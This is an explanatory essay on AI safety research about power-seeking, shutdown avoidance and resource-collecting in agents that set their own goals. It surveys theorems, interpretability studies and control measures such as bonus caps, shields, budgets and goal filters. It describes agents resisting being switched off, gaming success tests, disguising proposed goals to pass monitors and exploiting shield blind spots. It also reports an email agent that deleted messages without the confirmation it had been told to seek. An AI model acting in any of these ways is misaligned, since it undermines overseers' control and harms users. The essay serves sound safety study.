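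However, an agent that chooses its own goals could also succeed by going through the left-hand door and repeatedly choosing the one lever it can reach as its goal. A selection rule that favoured easy goals would encourage this, and the agent would have no use for more levers. Self-set goals therefore make options more valuable only if the agent chooses its next goal by something other than ease of success, such as novelty or learning progress.

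OaK is a mixed case because its main reward never changes, but it is uncertain which of the agent's skills and features will matter next. Its main value function estimates reward beyond the current subtask, so the agent would learn to accept a short-term loss to get a key that helped with many later subtasks, if having the key had led to more main reward in the past or its model predicted that it would.

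### From the best possible policy to a trained agent

All of this assumes an agent that behaves optimally, which real agents do not. Turner later considered the focus on optimal policies a serious mistake. In Turner's more recent view, reward is better understood as strengthening whatever computation led to it during training than as a goal the trained agent pursues. A dog trained with biscuits may sit on command without planning to get biscuits. Similarly, gaining power might be the best way for an agent to earn reward even if the agent has not learned to seek power.

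One reply is that the theorems do not require optimal behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, considered procedures that range from choosing perfectly to choosing at random, including some that learn from interacting with an environment. They found that the result depends on whether a procedure is retargetable, meaning that a change to its goal or some other setting can change which option it picks. If there are more ways to direct the procedure towards a larger set of options than towards a smaller one, most settings will lead it to choose from the larger set.

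How an agent chooses its actions also matters. A commenter on Turner's post *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong* replies that some algorithms maximise reward directly, because they search possible courses of action for the one that leads to the most reward. Agents like AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, combine this search with habits learned from it. OaK would also plan, so Turner's doubts apply less to it than to an agent that only repeats what training has strengthened.

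Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that training gives an agent some goal that fits its behaviour so far, but not necessarily the one its designers intended. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fitted what the agent did in training. They then consider an agent in a new situation, where one action switches it off and every other action leads to states it has never visited. Because rewards for unvisited states made no difference to the agent's behaviour in training, swapping them produces another goal that fits equally well. The counting argument therefore applies again.

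In this model, an agent that switches off receives the reward for being off only once, while an agent that stays on can return to some other states repeatedly. Such a state counts in the argument if the agent can expect more than one visit to it after discounting. A state that the agent can reach in 10 steps and revisit every 10 steps after that yields about 0.6 discounted visits with a discount of 0.9, about 1.6 with 0.95 and about 9.6 with 0.99, so only the more far-sighted agents have reason to stay on for it. If n states count, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid being switched off, which is at least three-quarters for three states and 99 per cent for 99.

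Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions, and several are doubtful for an agent like the robot vacuum cleaner. They assume that no reward is negative, but the vacuum cleaner loses ten points for each collision, so a clumsy one might do better switched off, with no reward, than moving around. They also assume that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it knew in training. But an OaK agent never stops training, and after a year in one building it would have direct evidence about most of what it could reach. It would have no such evidence about being switched off permanently, because it can't come back and learn from that.

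The most important assumption is that training picks a goal at random from all those that fit. Real training methods favour some goals over others, as they did in CoinRun. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that for very capable systems, training would favour goals that lead to power-seeking. An agent with such a goal would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and the high reward it earned would strengthen the goal. Designers, meanwhile, try to make training favour harmless goals. The fraction n/(n + 1) leaves out both influences, so it should not be read as the probability that a particular agent will resist being switched off.

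### Predicting an agent whose goals are unknown

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much of the argument still holds without the assumptions of reinforcement learning. Tarsney's agent has preferences about final outcomes and always chooses the option with the highest expected value. Its preferences are random in the weak sense that every outcome is equally likely to be a favourite, no set of preferences is ruled out in advance, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. In this framework, an agent is more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

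Tarsney proves that if one choice allows an agent to do everything another choice allows and more, a random agent is more likely to make the first choice. If that choice widens what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to make it. It will also accept some loss, or a small enough risk of a bad outcome, to do so. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. So does information that the agent gives up nothing to get, because it can always ignore what it learns.

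Few real choices are so clear, since most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney's proof that comparing power cannot always settle such choices uses a case similar to this example with four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

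| What the agent wants | Chance of getting it by ruling one outcome out | Chance of getting it by making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one bad outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| To get one good outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easily satisfied should take the first position, and one that is hard to satisfy should take the second. No measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Predicting the choice requires knowing something about where the goals come from.

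Such differences hardly matter for an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty, because it would do about as well as possible whatever it wanted. Tarsney therefore concludes that the thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of reaching nearly absolute power. It may predict little about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have many rivals, and where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life. Sutton's big world is closer to this second case. But the same world can be small for one agent and big for another, so the prediction would grow stronger as an agent became more capable relative to its surroundings.

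One agent's power, in Tarsney's sense, does not have to reduce anyone else's. In one of the paper's examples, each friend in a group ordering pizza would accept whatever toppings any other suggested, so everyone in the group has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to each other.

### Would an agent pursue everything that would help it?

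In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the argument moves too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. His example is that money would help with many of a person's goals, but it doesn't follow that the person would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught. People also care about others, fairness and the law. To show that AI agents threaten humanity, one would have to show that they would seek power to a catastrophic degree and accept the consequences for everyone else. Thorstad argues that Turner's theorems fall well short of showing this, since they mainly concern agents that avoid being shut down.

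Thorstad also questions whether counting states is a good way to predict what an agent will do. Suppose a designer replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does something like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see that these states are much alike and value them similarly. If so, the number of states was never a good guide to the agent's behaviour, and the fact that "off" is a single state shows little about whether the agent would avoid it.

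Thorstad argues more generally that many rearrangements of an agent's rewards can favour a behaviour without making it likely. In one example, Thorstad can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber, but that does not mean Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making crime much more likely. Similarly, an agent that learned its values from reasonably good training may be in little danger of having them rearranged.

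This is a good objection to using the theorem to predict what a single agent with a carefully chosen goal will do, but it is weaker when the agent sets its own goals. Such an agent really will have many goals, one after another, so nobody has to imagine other versions of it with different values. The count should include only the goals it will actually generate, each weighted by how often it comes up. For example, Dreamland would attract the agent only if it often set itself goals about sheep.

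Weighting the goals in this way can also reverse the result. If the agent chooses the lever on the left as its goal nine times in ten and splits the remaining tenth among the other three, the left-hand door gives it a 90 per cent chance of success and the right-hand door 10 per cent. It would accept a loss of up to 0.8 points to use the door with fewer options. Whether the agent seeks a resource depends on how useful the resource is for the goals that come up, which a developer could estimate by looking at the goal generator.

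Thorstad's argument that training will produce decent values relies largely on language models. GPT-4o was asked what it would do if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies and refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. An answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it could act. It also has little bearing on agents like OaK, which would not start from a huge store of human writing. Any values that restrain such an agent would have to come from its main reward, and nothing in the vacuum cleaner's reward corresponds to fairness or the law.

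In a 2025 response to Thorstad and another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, Tarsney accepts that their earlier work found real gaps in the case for convergence. Gallow had objected that power can be defined so that it is useful by definition, which makes its usefulness uninteresting. Tarsney replies that even simple results are informative, because they imply that agents will give up other things and take risks to gain power. Tarsney adds that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. But Tarsney doesn't claim that real agents will have random goals, and allows that some might be averse to power-seeking itself.

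Gallow and Thorstad also point out that an agent can keep its options open without taking options from people. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might close off some of the agent's options, for example by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. This depends on what the agent wants from people. If its goals involve only boxes and levers, a person who might lock the door is mostly an obstacle to those goals.

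Much of this dispute is about catastrophe, but an agent could be a nuisance or a danger well short of that. Thorstad grants that most people pursue money and other forms of power to some extent. An agent that did the same, restrained only by its reward, might collect keys and passwords it had no right to without trying to take over the world.

### Control without self-set goals

In 2019, OpenAI published an experiment in which agents learned to take control of objects although they had no curiosity reward and set themselves no goals. Two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. On each step, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. Neither team earned anything for touching an object. At the start of each game, the hiders had time to prepare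 while the seekers could not move.

Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and lock the boxes in place. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps before the seekers could reach them, or to bring them into the shelter. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it, so the hiders were denying a resource to their opponents. When the seekers later learned to ride on top of boxes, the hiders began locking the boxes in advance too.

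The world reset after every game, so the hiders could not build up a store of boxes, and nothing suggests that they valued ramps for any purpose beyond the game. They also had opponents, which the theorems of Turner and colleagues do not cover, and without opponents they would have gained nothing by locking a ramp. Still, a single fixed goal, chosen by people, was enough to make control of the ramps worth learning. In 2026, some language-model agents likewise went beyond their instructions while working on tasks people had given them.

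An agent can therefore seek resources and control without setting its own goals, so preventing it from setting them would not rule out this behaviour. Self-set goals do change which resources are worth having. The hiders had no use for a ramp once the game was over, and an agent with one known goal can ignore resources that do not help it reach that goal. An agent that learns across a long series of varied goals has a reason to keep those resources too, because a later goal might require them, even if each goal is harmless and a person has approved it.

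## Inspecting the goals an agent has set itself

To find out whether an agent collects keys because it needs them or because it has come to value them for themselves, people can watch what it does or inspect what it has stored. Inspecting most trained neural networks is hard because anything that amounts to a goal is spread across millions of unlabelled weights. OaK makes part of this easier because the agent has to store each subtask as a separate item. It learns an option for the subtask, plans with that option and may later delete both.

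### What the agent stores

In the design that Sutton and colleagues tested, a subtask consists of a feature's number and a bonus weight. Its option adds two lists of learned weights, one for estimating what the agent will get by carrying on and one for choosing actions, which held 72 and 288 numbers in the two-room maze. The agent doesn't store a list of the states where the option stops, but an auditor can calculate whether it would stop in any given state by comparing the stopping value with the estimate for carrying on. The option's model predicts the main reward along the way and the features at the end. OaK also needs some measure of how useful each option is to decide which to delete.

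An independent programming project, *oak_architecture*, shows what inspecting an agent's self-set goals could look like in software. It outlines an OaK agent and leaves the learning methods for others to fill in. It has separate record types for features, subtasks, options, how often the agent uses each item, how useful each item is, and decisions to delete items. Its smallest example returns a trace of every step, with the agent's state, action and current option, any new subtasks, and the planner's output. An auditor would need to save these traces, because the agent can run on the latest values alone.

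### Reading one record

Suppose the delivery robot that needs key cards for locked floors has a subtask for the feature "key cards held". This invented record shows the subtask on two dates. The predictions on both dates are for a test situation in which the robot has one card and a battery charge of 0.9.

| Entry | 1 March | 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weight, per card | 1 | 1 |
| Bonus weight, per card | 3 | 9 |
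| Predicted cards when the option stops | 2 | 4 |
| Predicted main reward along the way | 0 | −2 |
| Predicted battery charge at the end | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Share of planned situations in which this option has the largest total | 4% | 11% |

The bonus weight is one of the highest values the ordinary weight has reached, so a card must have been worth about 9 points at some time between March and June. The auditor should find out when and why. Perhaps a valuable parcel was stuck behind a locked door for an afternoon.

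The auditor can also work out what the robot would give up for cards while carrying out this option. Suppose a full battery is worth 10 points, a collision loses 10 points, and the time the trip takes doesn't matter. In June the option brings in three extra cards, worth 27 points at the bonus weight, but loses 2 points of main reward and 3 points' worth of battery charge. That leaves 22 points, so the robot would accept up to two collisions to get the cards. In March the same calculation left only 1 point, so it would not have accepted any.

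The planner uses the ordinary weight, so it would gain 3 points but lose 5 by fetching the three cards. In this situation it would leave the cards alone. But the auditor can predict that it will start fetching them if the ordinary weight rises above about 1.7.

The last row needs the most care, because a percentage is only one way to score how useful an option is, and a rise could mean that the building has locked more floors. To check, the auditor could list the situations in which the option ranks highest. If they all involve a parcel for a locked floor, the robot is treating cards as a means. If many involve no such parcel, its value function may have come to overrate cards, as the maze agent overrated keys.

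Some of these entries are easy to misread. Option models discount their predictions for time. With a discount of 0.99 per step, four cards after 50 steps appear as 2.4, so an auditor also needs the option's duration to recover the original number. A prediction of four cards may also be an average of eight cards half the time and none the other half.

### Gaps in the record

The most optimistic assumption in this example is that the feature has a readable label, "key cards held". Sutton and colleagues allow features to be hidden units of a neural network, which have a number but no name. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) points out that their method assumes someone has already described the world in separate features. In their mazes, each feature was a cell, so anyone could see what each subtask was for.

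An agent that learns its own features will be harder to interpret. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), an agent called Wayfarer learns options from patterns in its own representation of a game before it has received any informative reward. The researchers analysed those patterns using feature attribution, which estimates which parts of the input a number depends on. The agent did not need this analysis to learn or use its options.

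A feature's meaning can also change. In OaK every component keeps learning, so feature 212 might respond to key cards in March and to any small flat object in June, while keeping the same number and place in the record. An auditor could detect this by recalculating the feature each week on the same few thousand recorded situations. If the feature used to be high in the 300 situations that included a card and is now high in 900, the old label no longer fits.

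Blended options can also be hard to inspect. If a chord on the option keyboard that Sutton and colleagues proposed only mixes the behaviour of several options, no stopping value defines the mixture's goal. If the chord instead defines its own subtask, an auditor can at least see which features the agent is trying to raise and how much each one counts. That is a reason to prefer such chords, besides their greater ability.

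Harmless subtasks can also add up to a harmful plan. A robot may have one option for opening a fire door and another for putting down a parcel, which together prop the door open when used one after the other. An auditor can't look up such a plan, because the planner in the 2022 experiments looks only one option ahead and stores the result in the value function. To reconstruct the plan, the auditor has to find the best option in the present state, use that option's model to predict the state where it ends, and repeat from there. Errors in the models accumulate with each step. Checking every possible plan is impractical, since even 20 options allow 3.2 million sequences of five.

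### A goal that researchers could move

When an agent's goal isn't recorded anywhere, researchers have to look for it in the network. They had an early success with one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which sometimes ignored the cheese and went to the top right-hand corner, where the cheese had been during training. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Using three distances in the maze, they could predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, while always guessing that it would was right 71.4 per cent of the time. The agent seemed to have at least two goals, and the maze's layout helped determine which one it followed.

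They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 channels, the high numbers followed the cheese. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced the numbers in them with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place.

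The researchers could also move the goal by hand. When they set one number out of 32,768 to a high value, the agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. On small mazes, they scored how strongly the agent favoured the direct path to a chosen square. The score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it that the researchers had not found.

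A more serious gap for an auditor is that Mini and colleagues located the goal the designers wanted, reaching the cheese, but not the mechanism that sent the agent to the corner. That mechanism was evidently still active, because the agent was harder to redirect to squares farther from the route to that corner.

### Plans inside Sokoban players

More recent work has looked for plans. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. One type of network plays the game well without being given a world model or a planning method. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a representation in one such network that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead.

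In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues read these plans with linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to predict something from a network's internal numbers. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which side. Another predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate as it waited.

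A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tested whether changing the agent's plan would change its route. They built levels with a short route and a long one. Along the short route, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's internal numbers, and at the start of the long route they added the pattern for heading that way. They counted the intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

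| Route changed | Success with the probes' patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90.1–98.8% | 27.8–33.7% |
| The path of a box | 56.2–80.6% | 4.1–31.5% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The probes' patterns worked far more often than random patterns, but random patterns sometimes worked too, which is why such a comparison is necessary.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for the plan in a similar network without using probes. They inspected all 96 of its channels and found that 59 held parts of the plan. A high number at a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. When they erased what these channels remembered from earlier steps, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the memory of the other 37 reduced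 it by 10.5 per cent. Editing the channels for box movements made the agent take a different action of their choice 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent using probes. Editing those for the agent's own movements worked 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent using probes. They conclude that the probes had partly relied on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

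They also worked out how the network makes a plan. It extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet, and it sends negative numbers back along any route that hits an obstacle. This understanding let them improve the agent. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as large.

In training, the Sokoban agent lost 0.1 points for every step, so it should prefer short routes, but its plan channels do not represent a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because that one connects to the target first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. This mismatch between its internal goal and its reward is harmless in Sokoban, and an observer who saw only normal play would probably have missed it.

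These results show that people can find plans in a trained agent and change them. They are weaker evidence that people could discover a goal nobody suspected. Everyone knew the agent was trying to put boxes on targets, and Bush and colleagues chose in advance which ideas to look for. The networks were also easier to interpret because they had stopped learning and their channels line up with the squares of the board, but Taufeeque and colleagues still could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

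### Goals written in words

Agents built on language models often write their goals as sentences, as Voyager does in Minecraft. An auditor can read "collect ten planks" without any probes and search thousands of such goals for words like "password". But a readable sentence can still mislead. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) recommends separating the form of a goal's representation from its meaning. For an agent that practises, much of a goal's meaning lies in the test for success. If a robot's goal is "keep the hall clear" and it passes the test when a camera sees no objects, it can succeed by pushing everything behind the camera.

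An agent's behaviour may also depend on more than its stated goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square on a grid. In some grids it needed a key to open a door, and it always fetched the key. In others there was a key but no door. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of those runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. Someone who read only the instructions would not have predicted this attraction, which the researchers suggest arose because the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

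People wrote the goal in this experiment, so the experiment does not directly test self-set goals. But an agent that writes its own goals could have the same kind of bias and might write goals that reflect it.

Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model. They trained a small neural network as a probe, which could recover the model's map of the grid with about 70 per cent accuracy. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered map, so in those cases the model was probably pursuing its goal with a mistaken idea of where things were. An auditor who judged only by behaviour might have taken such a mistake for a different goal.

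Plans were harder to recover. A probe using the model's internal numbers from just before it answered predicted its next move 66.5 per cent of the time. The best result for the next five moves together was 7.3 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Changing the model's behaviour was harder still. The researchers replaced internal numbers with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, but this affected behaviour only when they did it in every layer at once and at particular places in the text, whereas changing a single number had been enough in the cheese maze. An agent whose goal is written in plain words may therefore have internal workings that are especially hard to check.

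### Can inspection keep up?

Steven Byrnes doubts that inspection will be enough for future agents that learn as people do. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he warns that some of what an agent learns may be too hard to describe, like the thousands of unspoken habits of a charismatic salesperson. If understanding one item takes careful study, people will struggle with millions. The agent will also keep changing, so people might have to pause it repeatedly to redo the analysis. A less careful company could then get ahead by letting its agent run without pauses. Byrnes supports interpretability as one part of a safety plan but objects to relying on it alone.

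The number of items may be the easiest of these problems to reduce, because AI systems can do much of the work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban player and asked whether such players form internal plans. The agents had no access to the internet or to the paper by Bush and colleagues. On average they rediscovered 8.33 of its 11 main findings, or 75.8 per cent. They were good at finding what the network represented but weaker at changing its behaviour, and they did not discover that it searches from both ends. Their language models may have seen the 2025 paper in training, but other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19.2 per cent of the findings, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the result.

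Du and Chung's agents still started with a good question from people, and they spent much effort on directions that human researchers would find unpromising. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations of networks' inner workings come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. A robot would have a wide range of tasks and changing inputs. OaK's subtasks would at least give the auditors a place to begin. An agent may have thousands of features but only enough memory for a few dozen subtasks, and the auditors could first inspect those with the largest bonuses or the greatest losses of main reward.

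Developers can inspect a continually learning agent without pausing it by studying a copy while the original keeps working. If the study takes a day, the results describe the agent as it was a day earlier, which is good enough for a feature whose meaning drifts over months. A bonus weight can jump in an afternoon, but an automatic alarm on the record would catch that at once. Both checks could miss a feature whose meaning changed within an hour.

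Keeping the record would also cost a company very little. Saving the six entries in the key-card table once a minute for each of 20 subtasks produces about 173,000 numbers a day, which take up less space than a typical photograph. Competition is more likely to discourage companies from studying copies, which is expensive, and from adopting any rule that makes the agent wait for the results before it uses a new skill.

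Byrnes's salesperson is the hardest case to answer. Auditors can sometimes learn about a feature they can't describe by deleting one option from a copy of the delivery robot and seeing what the copy stops doing. If it no longer visits the security desk, the deleted option contributed to those visits. This works when one item has a large effect, as the plan channels did in Sokoban. If thousands of small habits each make an agent slightly more likely to end up with other people's key cards, deleting any one of them will change almost nothing.

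## Limiting the goals an agent may set itself

If auditors find that a delivery robot has come to overrate key cards, they can delete the subtask responsible, but the robot may already have collected many cards by then. Developers can also set limits in advance, which range from changing one number in one subtask to changing the main reward.

### Caps on bonuses and on option length

In a reward-respecting subtask, the agent gets a bonus of (w̄ⁱ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s) for stopping in state s. A designer can cap it at a fixed number of points, B:

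bonus = the smaller of (w̄ⁱ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s) and B.

Capping only the bonus weight would not be enough for a resource that accumulates, because 3 points per card still adds up to 300 points for a hundred cards.

The cap limits how much main reward the agent will give up by following an option. If the agent stops at once, it gets at least the ordinary value of its present state, v. If it continues, it gets main reward m, along the way and afterwards, plus a bonus of at most B. It continues only if m + B is at least v, so its loss, v − m, can't exceed B. For example, if a collision loses the robot 10 points and B is 8, the robot will refuse a sure collision however many cards lie beyond it. It might still accept a 50% chance of a collision, which would lose it 5 points on average.

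A moderate cap won't necessarily slow learning much. In the two-room maze, planning stayed fast with bonus weights of 1 and 10, though Sutton and colleagues varied the weight to study planning, not safety. The cap's weakness is that v and m are the agent's own estimates. A robot that has not learned that breaking a door loses points will plan as if it loses none. The cap also applies to each run separately, so twenty runs could lose 160 points in total. And if the main value function overrates cards, the planner will send the robot to fetch them even when there is no bonus.

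A limit on option length ends the option after a fixed number of steps, even if continuing looks better. The agent has to include the time remaining in its state to predict when the option will end. This limit would interrupt an option that would otherwise collect coins forever, although the planner could choose the same option again. It would also rule out any single skill that takes longer than the limit, so the agent would have to build long skills from shorter ones. An option that ends halfway down a staircase may also leave a robot in a worse place than one that finishes.

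A designer could go further and shorten the horizon of the main reward. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes grants that an agent rewarded only for the next hour might have little motive to disempower people. But it would also lose the ability to make good long-term plans, which is much of the appeal of the agents that Silver and Sutton describe. If the designer limits only the options, the agent can still plan for the long term, but it also keeps most of its motive to disempower people.

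### Lists of forbidden features

A designer can remove some features from the ranking that an Alberta Plan agent uses to choose its subtasks, so that a delivery robot's "key cards held" feature, for example, never gets a bonus or an option. The robot still needs the feature in its state to tell which doors it can open. The drawback is minor and limited to deliveries to locked floors, which will be slow because the robot will not have practised fetching cards.

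The list works only if someone knows what each feature means, and learned features come without labels. Even with accurate labels, an allowed feature can substitute for a forbidden one. If each card adds five grams to the robot's tray, a subtask for making the tray heavier could teach the robot to collect cards. Byrnes calls the general problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". When a designer forbids one harmful plan, the agent finds the most similar plan that the rule does not cover.

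A list of permitted features is safer because it excludes unknown features by default. But OaK keeps making new features, and each would need approval before use.

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether a search can find good results without ever trying catastrophic ones. They suggest a simple benchmark in which an algorithm must discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. In a harder version, the algorithm gets lists of wanted and unwanted kinds of result, and must become good at producing the wanted kinds without stumbling on a good example of an unwanted one. A list of forbidden subtasks for OaK would face the same problem as the harder version, because an agent practising permitted subtasks can learn a forbidden skill by accident.

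### Checks that block actions

Shielding checks the agent's actions and leaves its goals unchanged. At each step the agent proposes an action, and a separate program predicts whether that action could lead to a forbidden state. If so, the program substitutes a safe action, such as braking. *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) suggests several ways to decide what counts as safe, such as keeping the agent within a set distance of behaviour that people already know to be safe. The paper, a revision of *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025), offers these as directions for research and does not test them.

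They also describe an incident that shows why the check should be outside the agent. A user had told an OpenClaw agent, an AI assistant with access to a real email inbox, to ask for confirmation before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the process that condenses it discarded this instruction, and the agent began deleting emails. The user could not stop it remotely. A separate program that held every deletion until the user approved it would not have relied on the agent's memory.

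A shield complicates learning. Suppose the robot proposes full speed near a staircase and the shield brakes instead. If the robot records the action it proposed, its world model will learn that full speed near stairs ends in a gentle stop, which does no harm until someone removes the shield. If the robot records the braking, its model stays accurate, but it learns nothing about what full speed would have done, so it may keep proposing full speed and relying on the shield.

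Even a good shield lets some dangerous actions through. If the robot proposes 100 dangerous actions a day and the shield misses one in a thousand, one gets through every ten days on average. The rate could rise if the robot learns which situations the shield misjudges and finds them rewarding. A shield also does little about harm that builds up through individually harmless steps, such as picking up a card. Safe reinforcement learning, which studies how to avoid irrecoverable mistakes during training, has a related limit. Turner (2022) points out in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that an agent trained with such methods can still end up behaving arbitrarily badly if the reward is wrong.

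### Limits on total cost

A designer can give the agent a budget. The agent then maximises its average reward subject to

average cost per step ≤ d,

where the designer chooses both the limit d and what counts as a cost. One common method subtracts μ × cost from the reward and adjusts μ as the agent learns, raising it while the agent is over budget and lowering it while the agent is under. With a fixed penalty, a large enough reward can justify any number of collisions. With a budget, the price of a collision keeps rising until the agent has few enough of them.

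Budgets suit resources that an agent sometimes needs. The delivery robot could incur a cost of 1 per hour for each key card it holds, with a limit of 48 a day. It could then hold two cards all day, but holding many more would soon use up the budget. It could also hold 48 cards for a single hour, so the daily budget may need to be combined with a limit on how many cards the robot holds at once. The robot will probably exceed the budget while μ is still adjusting. The budget also covers only the costs that someone thought to list, so a robot with a limit on cards might copy door codes instead. Turner notes that specifying every relevant constraint is hard in the same way as specifying the right reward.

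Sheth and colleagues propose a different kind of budget, which limits how much more complex or novel each of a system's products can be than the one before. An OaK agent could be limited to, say, three new subtasks a day. That would give auditors time to examine each subtask, but it would directly slow learning, especially in an unfamiliar building, where the agent has the most to learn.

### Filters on proposed goals

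An agent that generates many goals can have them filtered before it practises any, either by people or by a model that predicts what people would choose. Ecoffet and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which human choices made a search for novelty more efficient, and they suggest studying whether such choices also make the results safer. They find some encouragement in animal breeding, where breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations by selecting from natural variation. Interventions in whole ecosystems have gone less well. For example, cane toads released in Australia caused great damage and did nothing about the problem they were meant to solve.

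People cannot review every goal an agent might set itself. Spending one minute on each of the 1,048,575 chords of a 20-key option keyboard would take a person about two years without sleep. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore suggest learning a model of human preferences from a limited number of judgements, and Sheth and colleagues suggest letting monitors that need little compute screen everything and pass doubtful cases to people. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 goals a day, ten of them harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful goals and 5% of the rest. People would then have about 58 goals to review each day, and the monitor would miss one harmful goal.

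That rate would probably get worse over time, because the monitor learned from past goals and an agent that seeks novelty keeps proposing unfamiliar ones. If the agent also earns reward for getting its proposals approved, it has a reason to describe them in harmless terms. A goal described as "tidy the security desk" might pass the filter and still teach the robot to pick up other people's cards.

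### Fading out the reward for curiosity

Some limits apply to what the agent values. If a curiosity reward is necessary mainly at the start, the designer can multiply it by a weight that shrinks over time. For example, the vacuum cleaner earns one point a minute for cleaning and three units of learning progress a minute in the neighbours' flats. With a weight of 0.5 on progress, exploring is worth 1.5 points a minute, so the robot stays away from home. If the weight halves every 30 days, exploring becomes less rewarding than cleaning after about 18 days, and the robot should come home once its value function reflects the change. It keeps the skills it learned while exploring.

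Letting an agent's curiosity fade after a training period fits poorly with the Alberta Plan. The Alberta Plan, by Sutton and colleagues, rules out special training periods when rewards count for more or less than at other times, though it allows that some situations may justify an exception. Learning also never finishes in a world much bigger than the agent, so a robot whose curiosity has faded may adapt badly when its owner moves house.

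The designer could instead tie the weight on curiosity to performance, raising it when the main reward falls. The same rule would then apply throughout the agent's life. But an agent that planned ahead to collect both rewards might do its main job badly to keep its curiosity reward high. There is little direct evidence on fading. Researchers could usefully remove the curiosity reward from an agent that has long had it and test, a few months later, whether the agent behaves like one that never had it.

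### Attainable utility preservation

None of these limits targets power as such. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, which Turner and colleagues developed, does so by penalising an agent for changing how well it could achieve other goals. The designer supplies n extra reward functions, which may be random, and the agent learns how much reward it could obtain under each. Its own reward becomes

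R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × [|Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|].

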